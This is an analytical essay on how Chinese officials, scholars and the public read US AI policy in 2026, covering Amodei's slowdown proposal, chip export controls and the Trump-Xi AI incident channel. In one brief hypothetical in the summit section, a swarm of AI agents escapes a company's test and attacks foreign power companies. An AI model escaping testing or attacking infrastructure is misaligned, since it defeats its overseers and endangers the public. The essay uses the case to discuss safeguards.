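Global Times also claimed that Amodei's real purpose was to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of the global governance of AI. The second claim is wrong, because his proposal made China's cooperation necessary for a global slowdown. The commentary agreed with him that this cooperation was necessary, arguing that Chinese AI was too large a part of the world's supply to leave out and that a slowdown without China would be pointless. It also accepted that rapid progress in AI had created a real danger of losing control of the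 technology, but it did not propose a way to slow AI that Beijing would find fair.

In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report reprinted by People's Daily, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls Amodei's proposal contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims can go together, since governments have often negotiated limits on weapons while competing to build them. But to use a restriction in bargaining, a negotiator has to offer to lift it in return for something. Amodei presented the controls as protection against China and did not suggest that China could get them lifted by making concessions.

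*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of American studies at Fudan University, as saying that American officials feared China would catch up if they slowed down or regulated more tightly. He worried that Washington was therefore neglecting safety and long-term risks in order to contain China. His account fits what Trump and Johnson had just said, but it fits Amodei's position less well because Amodei was asking for more regulation.

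### Suspicion of Amodei's motives

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Chinese companies were competing with it by giving away cheap, capable models, and Amodei wanted to restrict their access to American technology. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who had worked with Amodei, added that describing AI as decisive for national security makes an AI company look like "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

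Anthropic had money at stake, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) shows Amodei at the company's stock market debut on 19 November. Commercial interest explains why a company would want controls on its Chinese competitors, but it explains less well why the company would invite outside inspectors into its offices and ask for limits on its own speed. Liu's point about barriers partly explains this, because a rich company can bear such rules more easily than a small one.

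Chinese readers' suspicion also came from the way they analyse American politics. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what Americans do, and often miss how deeply some Americans believe what they say. She describes telling a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei thought democracies should be the ones to dominate such a powerful technology, and that the export controls followed from this. He was baffled, and found this almost too simple to be the whole explanation.

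If Zhang is right, many Chinese critics have misjudged Amodei's motive, but correcting the mistake would hardly reassure Beijing. If he sincerely believes that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, he has reason to keep supporting controls even at a loss, when a company seeking profit might drop its support.

Some Chinese engineers reacted more angrily than the officials did. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that within a year AI would probably match him at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. He said he kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He saw the same race that worried Amodei but drew the opposite conclusion, that the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone. He likened Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.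 Zhang reports that most comments she saw on Chinese technology forums supported him, and that several large Chinese media outlets covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Liu did not discuss government policy in the post, but any slowdown in China would depend on engineers like him.

### Whether "slow down" and "do not stop" share one aim

On 16 September Global Times published a broader claim, that the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused to stop were not really opponents. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, bases this on interviews with Chinese trade and technology analysts. Qi's argument is roughly that Trump and Johnson refused a moratorium because China might win, while Amodei would accept a slowdown only if the United States stayed ahead, and wanted tighter controls on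 China to make sure of it. The two camps therefore disagreed about how to keep the lead but agreed that China must not have it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected nothing to come of the calls to slow down, because every company wanted "others to slow down while they keep running".

Good evidence supports the first part of this. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without giving up the American lead. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic also urged tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' computing power so that democracies could establish a "commanding lead". That September, government agencies warned of Chinese distillation, another of Amodei's complaints.

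But the two camps disagreed about chip export controls, which were supposed to be their common ground. Amodei wanted no powerful AI chips sold to China, while the Trump administration was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to ByteDance, Tencent and others. A Chinese critic could reply that the sales were meant to make China dependent, but by that reasoning any American policy on chips would count as containment.

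The claim also fits other American supporters of a slowdown poorly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recounts that in July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The group then proposed ways to regulate AI within the United States and said its focus was reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A domestic limit would be poorly suited to containing China because it would slow American companies first.

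Some American opponents of a slowdown made that complaint, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. American critics thought the plan would help China and Chinese critics thought it would hurt China, partly because they focused on different halves of it. Slowing American companies would help China catch up, while tightening the controls would set it back. The net effect would depend on how well each half worked, which nobody could know in advance.

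Other Americans accepted part of the Chinese objection. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing would not much like his remedy, though. He thinks Washington should use "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip and give it up in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing.

Chinese analysts were therefore right that most of the prominent Americans in the debate wanted to stay ahead, but they had much less evidence that the safety argument was only a cover for that wish. If it were, Beijing would gain nothing by discussing safety in negotiations. Americans who want both safety and a lead, however, might accept a smaller lead in return for more safety.

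### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 24 September. The American record is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its title echoes the condition of "fairness and reciprocity" that Washington had attached in May to Beijing's formula of strategic stability. As quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the document records two agreements about AI:

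- a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November;
- a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

Trump gave AI a new name, "super intelligence," because he thought the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. According to the White House, Xi's side agreed to use the new name too.

The incident channel was new. If a swarm of agents like the one in Amodei's essay escaped from an American company's test and began attacking Chinese power companies, Chinese officials might well take it for an attack by the American government. American officials could quickly call to say it was an accident, and the call might help both sides stop it.

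Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), whereas only Beijing recorded Biden's denials of containment. But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company discovered that its agents had broken into a Chinese network, Washington might prefer not to tell Beijing.

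The channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. But US agreement to it reveals little about American intentions, since a government determined to hold China back would also want to avoid an accidental conflict.

Analysts told CBS and the Associated Press that although the summit had produced no major breakthrough, the working groups it set up might keep disputes from escalating. The agreements on AI committed the two countries to talk, but did not commit either one to slow AI development, and they included no promises to China about chips.

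### The remote-access rule

Less than two months later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department acted on one of the requests in Amodei's essay by filing its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Export controls normally apply to the movement of goods, so they work badly when the customer never receives the goods. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre sends data abroad and gets a finished model back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. The new rule therefore requires the chips' supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will rent them out on a large scale to companies headquartered in China.

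The department reasoned that a ban on sales alone leaves a large gap, because a company that rents 10,000 chips for three months can train the same model as one that owns them. Officials had known about the gap since at least 2023, when they asked for comments on such rentals.

However, the rule does not match the department's statement that it objects only to uses that threaten national security. The rule applies based on where a customer has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese online shop as well as a supplier to the Chinese armed forces. American officials can answer, as they did in 2022, that they cannot reliably tell which Chinese customers will help the military. But the rule still counts as containment under the Chinese definition, because it restricts civilian development.

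It also came at a bad time for Chinese companies. Beijing was limiting how many H200s they could bring to the mainland in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, which made computing power abroad more valuable to them.

A Chinese reader who believed the proposed slowdown was a cover for containment could find support in the order of events. In September an American executive had published an essay asking for a slowdown at home and tighter controls on China, and by November the government had tightened the controls without limiting the pace of American companies. But the essay probably did not cause the new controls. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on cloud access in January, and Kessler had promised new chip rules in July. The White House had also given safety some attention. Amodei later wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar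 to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

Before the leaders met, China's foreign ministry condemned "long-arm jurisdiction" and the overstretching of national security, and its commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi. The commerce ministry's charge makes sense only under Beijing's own definition of the May formula. Neither the Busan truce nor the May formula, as Washington published them, ruled out new controls, and the September agreements on AI covered only talks and an incident channel.

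Beijing's complaint about the timing was stronger. Washington could have shown respect for the new dialogue by waiting a week or by explaining the rule there first. Xi kept the appointment anyway.

### Military AI in Shenzhen

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If that is right, the agreement is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but weaker, because it requires only human involvement.

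Bessent's description is broader than the Lima sentence, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers military decisions in general, which could include choosing a target for a drone or deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. But Bessent spoke only of humans being involved, whereas Biden and Xi had affirmed human "control". An officer who approves 100 targets in a minute is involved in the decision but has little control over it, because there is no time to examine any of them.

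The two statements also differ in authority. Biden's and Xi's governments published the nuclear sentence in almost identical words, so each can quote the other's text, whereas Bessent was describing a conversation. For his account to have the same authority, Beijing would have to publish the commitment in its own name, preferably in Chinese wording that specified how much a human must do. American officials have often refused to be bound by Chinese accounts of what their presidents promised, and Beijing could do the same with Bessent's account.

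Like the nuclear pledge, even a joint text would reveal little about American intentions towards Chinese technology.

### Amodei's later proposals

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for the American half of Amodei's plan. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the development of the most advanced systems more generally. Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators, and it promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

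These proposals weaken Ma's claim that every company wanted only others to slow down, because the law would restrict Anthropic too. But the voluntary wait was only fourteen days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said researchers could use.

Amodei's proposals for China changed little. He praised the White House for the incident channel, but said Washington should seek coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official would conclude that cooperating on safety was not expected to ease the controls. Amodei also wrote that a pause in AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

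A week later, on 6 December, he was more open to a pause, provided that China took part. He wrote on X that the American industry should not pause alone. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through export controls and better security, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

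In that scenario, neither government has to believe the other's assurances. Each acts for its own reasons, as both did when they promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. There is some evidence that Chinese leaders have their own worries about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had written an article calling for a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks to be set up faster. But a country can manage risks without slowing down, and leaders who think foreign controls are meant to keep China behind may decide that slowing down is the greater danger.

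## How Chinese scholars disagree about American intentions

Chinese leaders do not disclose their private judgement of American intentions, so the most detailed public reasoning comes from scholars. Few of them deny that Washington wants to limit Chinese technology. They disagree about how permanent that aim is, whether anyone in Washington could change the policy, and how far the two countries can cooperate on AI in the meantime. Some well-known scholars belong to more than one camp.

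### Containment and the balance of power

Many scholars explain American policy by China's growing strength. They argue that a leading state, whoever governs it, will try to slow a rival that is catching up, and that its promises to that rival are therefore tactical. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences make this case in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* (2026). They write that Washington stepped up containment after China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 and is bound to keep strengthening it as China grows. They call containing China one of the few aims that Republicans and Democrats share.

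Trump's friendliness does not change their view. They think he competes with China indirectly, by remaking the American state and economy and by reshaping the international order, partly through exports of AI chips. They say this indirect approach makes American intentions harder to read and rivals less likely to react strongly. They suggest that hawks such as Rubio may be quiet because these policies already achieve much of what the hawks wanted.

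By that reasoning, both hostile and friendly statements fit the containment theory, so nothing Trump says could count against it. But the theory would be hard to defend if Washington loosened its technology controls for years, without Chinese pressure over rare earths, while China kept catching up. The H200 sales are a small step in that direction, though Washington withheld its best chips.

Wang and Jiang also argue that China's growing military and financial strength might discourage American adventurism, because a clash would do more damage to both countries. They describe relations as a "strategic stalemate" (战略相持), a term from Mao Zedong's writing on the war against Japan for a stage in which neither side can win quickly. An American promise made during a stalemate shows that confrontation would currently do the United States serious harm, and the promise could lapse when that harm would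 be smaller.

CICIR's specialists on the United States, whose technology colleagues had predicted in 2025 that controls would only tighten, also adopted the term. CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), dated the day Trump arrived in Beijing, used it and called for the two countries to find a way to coexist. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, was blunter about AI. According to East View Press' *AI for good*, Li said Washington sees leadership in AI as central to its global position, and that some Americans stretch the concept of national security to justify containment.

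Other scholars reach similar conclusions from different evidence:

- Wang Jisi of Peking University spoke in December 2025 of a structural confrontation and of American containment in both geopolitics and economics. He rejected the idea that Washington had "attitude, not strategy" towards Beijing, according to The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025).
- Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in Carter Center's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, reads Trump's National Security Strategy as a contest over who controls the "material and technological foundations of power".
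- Zhang Yuyan, an economist, thinks full decoupling unlikely but expects Washington to keep its "small yard, high fence" in order to hinder China's rise, according to Pekingnology's *Zhang Yuyan on the Trump Administration’s Trade War*.

Yan Xuetong said in 2023 that Americans wanted to contain China's overall power, and he has not become more trusting since. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, quotes Yan and his Tsinghua colleague Sun Xuefeng as writing that China still sees the United States as "the top strategic threat". But Yan expects little risk of direct war in 2035, despite intense rivalry over AI, including artificial general intelligence. Jia writes in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* that the two countries may also develop rules to keep their competition from causing a catastrophe.

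### A Washington that can change course

Wu Xinbo of Fudan University accepts that China and the United States are rivals but thinks American policy depends on who governs and what the policy costs. In *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, Wu (2025) points out that Washington has redefined the relationship before. It stopped trying to contain China in 1972 and cooperated with it against the Soviet Union, chose in the mid-1990s to support China's modernisation, and replaced engagement with competition in Trump's first term. Wu sees another chance to redefine the relationship under Trump because, in his view, Trump does not view China ideologically.

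Wu also thinks the technology controls have backfired by costing American companies revenue in China and leading Beijing to invest more in its own technology, so Washington has a selfish reason to loosen them. He proposes that Washington loosen the controls in return for Chinese restraint on rare earths, and that it take civilian companies off the Entity List.

Such a bargain would also be weak, because each earlier understanding in his history collapsed when American interests or leaders changed, and a later president could restore whatever controls Trump lifted. Wu gives Huawei as an example of a civilian company and says such firms should not be targets "simply because they are technologically competitive". But Washington gave other reasons for listing Huawei, and calling it civilian assumes what is in dispute.

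Da Wei of Tsinghua makes a more modest claim in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026). He describes May's "strategic stability" formula as a new equilibrium, in which a confident Beijing and a pragmatic Washington can stop the relationship getting worse and perhaps cooperate more. A year earlier, in remarks reported in China-US Focus' *Stability Without Improvement*, he had said that neither side had much incentive to improve relations but both were focused on managing risk. His argument requires only that Washington sees confrontation as doing it more harm than good, so it could hold even if Wang and Jiang are right about American motives. CISS, the Tsinghua research centre that Da directs, has been more pessimistic about technology, forecasting that the American "technology blockade" would probably shift from "transactional shocks" to "systemic containment" whatever the result of the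 2026 midterm elections.

Some scholars put more weight on divisions among Americans. Shao Yuqun of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wrote in 2023 that both American parties saw China as the most formidable competitor but differed over how to deal with it, according to US-China Perception Monitor's *Chinese Experts on ‘Delusions of Détente’* (2023). Cai Cuihong of Fudan describes differences among government agencies in an interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai says the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies lean towards restricting a technology early because they plan for the worst case. In Cai's account, the Commerce Department must also consider whether a ban would make American companies lose their markets and speed up Chinese substitutes, while the State Department considers whether allies will follow.

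American companies are divided too. Cai notes that Nvidia wants to keep selling all but its most advanced chips, Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models. If Washington is this divided, even a Chinese official who doubts a presidential assurance can find it useful, because Americans who want to sell chips or avoid a crisis can quote it against their opponents.

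The same division makes the assurance less reliable. Before the May summit, researchers at Fudan's AI governance centre identified three American attitudes to AI talks. Some Americans wanted to combine talks with maximum pressure, some wanted to manage shared risks, and some saw the calm as time for both countries to build their strength. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) warns that political fragmentation and disagreements among agencies could make it harder to carry out whatever the leaders agreed. Jia Qingguo of Peking University calls the calm under Trump a "fragile stability" that domestic and allied pressures could upset, according to Pekingnology's *Jia Qingguo*.

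The remote-access rule of November 2026 fits this reading poorly. The Commerce Department, which answers to Trump, issued it in the week he met Xi, so it was not a case of a hostile Congress constraining a friendly president. Either Trump accepted the rule or he did not control his own department, and neither would encourage Beijing to rely on his word. Cai also says in the interview that Americans disagree about "how to compete, where the limits lie, and what price is worth paying", but not about whether to compete. If Cai is right, the controls would become more or less severe depending on which Americans prevail, but they would not end.

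### Cooperation without trust

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in March 2026 that China and the United States could cooperate on AI without first agreeing about intentions. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) accepts that many people in China believe American talk of security hides a wish to contain China's development. The two governments already share several fears, including losing control of military AI, but Xiao thinks this has rarely led to cooperation because each first asks whether a proposal would help the other side.

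Xiao also thinks that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually in security policy, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for cooperating at all. An American proposal to start with inspections and improve relations later may therefore seem backwards to Chinese officials.

Xiao argued that AI weakens the case for waiting because an accident with a powerful system could cross borders regardless of how the two governments viewed each other. Xiao proposed limited technical cooperation, such as exchanging information about AI failures and setting up crisis channels, to "reduce the probability of miscalculation" rather than to establish trust.

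At the Washington summit six months later, Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents despite deep distrust, which supports this argument. But the channel is new. If either government hid a serious accident from the other, or used the channel to gather intelligence, that would be good evidence that rivalry matters more to them than shared danger, even where cooperation requires little of them.

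Xiao's argument is much weaker evidence that the United States will restrain its own AI. A government that fears accidents has a reason to warn its rival about them, but it may still think it is safest to stay ahead. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown only days before he agreed to the channel. Cai also favours notifying the other side about accidents and developing common safety tests, but does not expect early cooperation on core model capabilities or advanced chips. The Chinese texts therefore support the prediction that Washington will be cautious about accidents, but hardly any of them predict that danger will lead it to slow down.

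### From who may buy to how capable China may become

In an interview published in August 2026, Cai says that Washington's controls during Trump's first term focused mainly on who might obtain a technology. They restricted particular companies and transactions, and the listing of Huawei was typical.

Under Biden, Washington began to ask what sets the "ceiling on capability" and looked for points it could control throughout the production of advanced AI, from chip design, manufacturing and software tools to fast memory and model training. Cai argues that each added point of control enlarged the "small yard", because Washington was now trying to control "the entire process" that generates China's most advanced AI.

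Cai sees a wider American aim in Trump's second term, to dominate the global AI market. CICIR's researchers took a similar view in 2025. In Cai's view, officials now also have more discretion and bargain more openly over individual products, and the repeal of some of Biden's rules does not amount to a relaxation.

This change matters for the charge of containment because a limit on the capability of Chinese AI is much closer to containment in the Chinese sense than a control on a particular recipient. A company under a recipient control may get it lifted by changing its conduct, as ZTE did in 2018 when it accepted American terms and got its supplies back. A company can't escape a capability limit this way, since a hospital software firm with a perfect record faces the same limit as a military contractor.

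The stages overlap more than Cai suggests. The first Trump administration was already limiting capability in 2020, when it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's most advanced processors, although that rule was aimed at one company. Biden also kept adding recipients to the Entity List. But the performance limits of October 2022 and the aims the Commerce Department announced in December 2024 support Cai's main point.

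A limit on capability isn't necessarily hostile. Governments have accepted limits on how far a country may enrich uranium because the same process can make material for a power station or a bomb, and because inspectors can check the limit. The American limits on Chinese AI differ in that China did not agree to them, they do not bind the United States, and no Chinese promise or inspection would lift them.

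### What the controls reveal about motive

Many Chinese texts infer hostile intent directly from US controls on advanced chips. That inference is weak if it rests only on the existence of the controls, because a state would restrict chips whether it wanted to prevent their military use or hold back a rival. In an invented example, 90 percent of governments with the military motive would restrict the chips, as would 95 percent of those with the rival motive. An observer who first thought the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of the rival motive at 51 percent. A further detail of the controls that is twice as likely under the rival motive would raise that to 68 percent, so the details of the controls are much more informative than their existence.

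| Detail | Guarding against military use | Holding back a rival | American record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies covered | Those with serious military uses | Also those that only make China richer | Strictest on AI chips and chipmaking tools, which serve both purposes; most other chips unrestricted |
| Civilian buyers | Sales where someone can verify the use | Refusal even then | Normally refused until 2026; some H200 licences since; the remote-access rule covers any company headquartered in China |
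| China's own chip industry | Pressure on suppliers to the armed forces | Pressure on the whole industry | An official aim in December 2024 was to impair it |
| Chinese success in civilian AI | Little reaction | New restrictions | Reports in 2026 that officials were considering limits on Chinese models |

The record mostly supports the American account of the restrictions' scope. The ethane restrictions of May 2025 had little to do with weapons, but Washington imposed them during the dispute over rare earths and soon reversed most of that spring's measures. Trump has also sought more trade with China, which a government determined to keep the country poor would be unlikely to do.

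The evidence on civilian buyers is mixed. If the US government cared only about holding China back, it would have had little reason to license H200 sales to Chinese internet companies. Researchers at Fudan University nevertheless see the licences as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power that could narrow the gap, rather than as a sign of softer policy. The conditions of the sale and the November rule both fit that interpretation.

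The stated aim of impairing China's chip industry is consistent with either a desire to hold back a rival or a purely military motive. An official concerned only with military uses might still want to impair the industry, because Washington cannot deny the Chinese armed forces chips that China makes for itself.

American reactions to Chinese progress can be hard to interpret. The Chinese model Kimi K3 caused alarm in the United States in 2026, and Cai expected measures that could push Chinese models out of the American market without a formal ban. Such measures might be meant to protect American customers from spying or American companies from cheaper competitors. Keeping Chinese models out of defence systems would suggest concern about spying, while a ban that also covered harmless uses on users' own computers would suggest concern about competition.

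Neither description captures another possible motive, concern about artificial general intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls Biden's chip policy a "containment strategy" and attributes it partly to this concern. An official who feared the technology would have reason to limit the capability of civilian AI as well, since the danger would come from the system itself. But Washington restricted China without setting a comparable limit on American companies, so it mainly feared that China would develop the technology first or come too close, rather than fearing it in anyone's hands.

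In AI, the two motives may produce nearly the same policy. If American officials believe that general AI capability is military power, they will guard against military use by holding back Chinese AI. The controls are good evidence that Washington wants to limit how capable Chinese AI becomes, an aim it states openly in its documents, but much weaker evidence that it wants to keep China poor. Beijing's charge of containment is therefore well supported for AI and advanced chips, but poorly supported for the Chinese economy as a whole.

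Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that the United States under Trump is not now organising to hold back China's development, since Trump has weakened some technology policies and has no interest in rallying allies to contain China. But he also lists new restrictions on Chinese drones and robots, and notes that the goal of Trump's AI plan is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He thinks Beijing may give more weight to published strategies like this than to Trump's compliments.

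### What the Chinese public thinks

Surveys show that most Chinese people share the suspicion. CISS questioned people online in July and September 2025 and obtained 2,000 valid responses from adults in mainland China. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), whose authors include Da and Xiao, gives these levels of agreement with three statements about American strategy:

- The United States is trying to contain China's development and rise: 78.84 percent.
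- It hopes to cooperate with China for common prosperity: 14.88 percent.
- It hopes for healthy competition with China: 12.95 percent.

The figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people agreed with more than one statement. The survey also included an experiment in which some respondents read positive, negative or neutral news reports before answering questions about the United States, while a control group read nothing. On a scale of 0 to 100, those who read negative reports gave the United States an average of 35, the control group 41 and those who read positive reports 48. Opinion therefore depends partly on recent news coverage, and the reports may also have influenced the answers about containment.

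An earlier Tsinghua poll, cited by Carter Center (2025), found that 87.6 percent of respondents thought the United States was actively trying to limit China's development. The later figure is lower, but suspicion may not have fallen. The question was worded differently, and CISS had since added neutral and "don't know" options to some questions.

Another survey suggests that the Busan truce did not reassure most people. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu 2026) reports that 73 percent of 2,506 adults called the United States a threat to China's national security between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026, almost entirely after the truce. In a pilot survey of 1,428 people the previous summer, 61 percent had done so, but the slightly different wording makes the size of the increase uncertain. At the same time, 68 percent of respondents in the later survey saw a common interest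 with the United States in technological innovation. Like Yan and Xiao, many respondents apparently think that a country can be both a threat and a partner in some things.

These surveys cover the public, not specialists. In CSIS's *Surveying the Experts*, conducted at the end of 2025, only 5 percent of the American experts surveyed thought that China saw the United States as a normal partner for cooperation and competition. Chinese experts' own opinions are known mainly from what they publish.

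### How freely the scholars can disagree

Xi said in 2023 that the United States was leading an all-round effort to contain China. A scholar who denied this in print would be contradicting the party's general secretary, so scholars' near-unanimous agreement is weak evidence of what they privately believe. Their disagreements about how long containment will last and what could weaken it are more informative because Xi left those questions more open.

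Published opinion also follows official needs. Hass reports that Chinese journals have carried far fewer articles about American decline since Trump returned to office, a change that suits a government trying not to insult him. Eight days after Xi proposed the "strategic stability" formula in May 2026, CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026) announced an academic article by Da and a doctoral student explaining "this important concept". Hass adds that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has discouraged officials from taking initiatives that might reveal disagreement with him. That could leave optimistic scholars without allies in government even when they can publish.

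Chinese scholars still disagree within these limits. Wang and Jiang list five objections to their own term "strategic stalemate", including that China is still the weaker country and that Mao's stalemate was followed by a counter-offensive, which is not what Beijing says it wants. Wu went further in his American article, writing that China must clarify its claims in the South China Sea and should not use its military superiority to expand its control there.

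Foreign readers have to consider whom a scholar is trying to persuade. Da's hopeful article appeared in the American magazine Foreign Affairs sixteen days before the Washington summit. *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (Ruberry, 2026) treated it as a possible sign of Beijing's thinking, but it could also have been meant to encourage Americans. Readers can check whether a scholar makes the same case at home, as Wu did in January 2026. According to Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), he told a Chinese magazine whose publisher belongs to the foreign ministry that Washington was adjusting its strategy because its tools of pressure were becoming less effective.

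## What Beijing would need to see before believing an offer of AI restraint

Chinese officials have not published a list of what would make them believe an American president's offer to limit AI development in the United States if China did the same. But their public demands, Chinese scholars' proposals and Beijing's own conduct point to five conditions. Officials' demands show what Beijing wants to be seen asking for, which may be more than it needs. Scholars explain their reasoning but do not make the decisions. Conduct is harder to fake than words, but outsiders can usually explain it in more than one way.

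### What Chinese officials ask for

Relief from export controls is Beijing's oldest demand. In Tianjin in 2021, Wang Yi wanted Washington to remove nearly everything. China's foreign and commerce ministries asked for less when they responded to the US remote-access rule in November 2026. Xinhua reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to the rule as interference in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry asked Washington to return to "resolving differences through consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times. Neither ministry called for an end to the older chip controls in its statement. Beijing surely wants them gone, but these statements are closer to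 a demand for no new controls while the two governments are talking.

Chinese officials also demand equal status, and the wording of that demand changed during 2026. In May the White House added "fairness and reciprocity" to the formula of strategic stability, and the Chinese texts omitted the phrase. By November Xi had adopted it. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, quotes him as saying the relationship now rests on 尊重、公平、对等. The official English version, a Xinhua report on the Chinese government's website, translates this as "respect, fairness and reciprocity". But 对等 (*duideng*) usually describes parties of equal standing, which "reciprocity" does not imply. An American official may take "reciprocity" as permission to answer Chinese conduct with a new restriction, while a Chinese official may take *duideng* to rule out terms that one side writes for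 the other.

Xi's third demand was that the two sides carry out what their leaders had agreed, which he called the key, and that their teams keep up with the leaders in communicating. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. If that plan included even a promise to consult before issuing new controls, Beijing would have something it lacked in November, an agreed text by which to judge the next control.

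### What Chinese scholars and commentators add

Chinese commentators have been the most insistent that any limits must bind American companies too. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies calling for a slowdown were "accelerating on every front that matters", including computing power, new models and preparations for stock market listings. The article goes too far in treating this as proof of an ulterior motive, since a company may want a rule that binds everyone and still race until it gets one. But it is reasonable for Beijing to want such a rule for American companies before believing an offer. Trump had shown no interest in one. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*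 (2026).

Chen Changhua (2026) argues in the Caixin column *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* that unless China and the United States agree on how to regulate AI, neither will slow down alone, however worried each becomes. He cites a ranking in which American companies had built 16 of the 27 most capable language models and Chinese companies 9. A limit on one country's laboratories would therefore leave many strong competitors unrestricted. Abiri (2026) suggests in the Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the official dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could apply equally to companies in both countries without requiring anyone to slow down.

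According to Phoenix Television's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the time was not right for a comprehensive agreement or a "grand deal" on AI, and that China and the United States should discuss separate issues on separate tracks, following the principle of *duideng*. He thought the American proposal for notifying each other of AI incidents was technically feasible if the two sides first settled its scope and points of contact. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he adds that they should name the responsible departments and bring officials and technical experts together regularly. His Tsinghua colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

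These details would help each government check the other's conduct. If both had agreed in writing that an AI agent's attack on a foreign power company required a call within a day, Beijing could recognise a failure to call as a breach. Without a written agreement, Washington could say it had not thought the incident serious enough to require a call.

### What Beijing's conduct suggests

Beijing seems to doubt that American promises will last. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, says Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions inside the administration, and she calls Trump "Xi's best option". Trump's assurance in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem covered only the time he and Xi are in charge, so taken literally, it expires when his term ends in January 2029.

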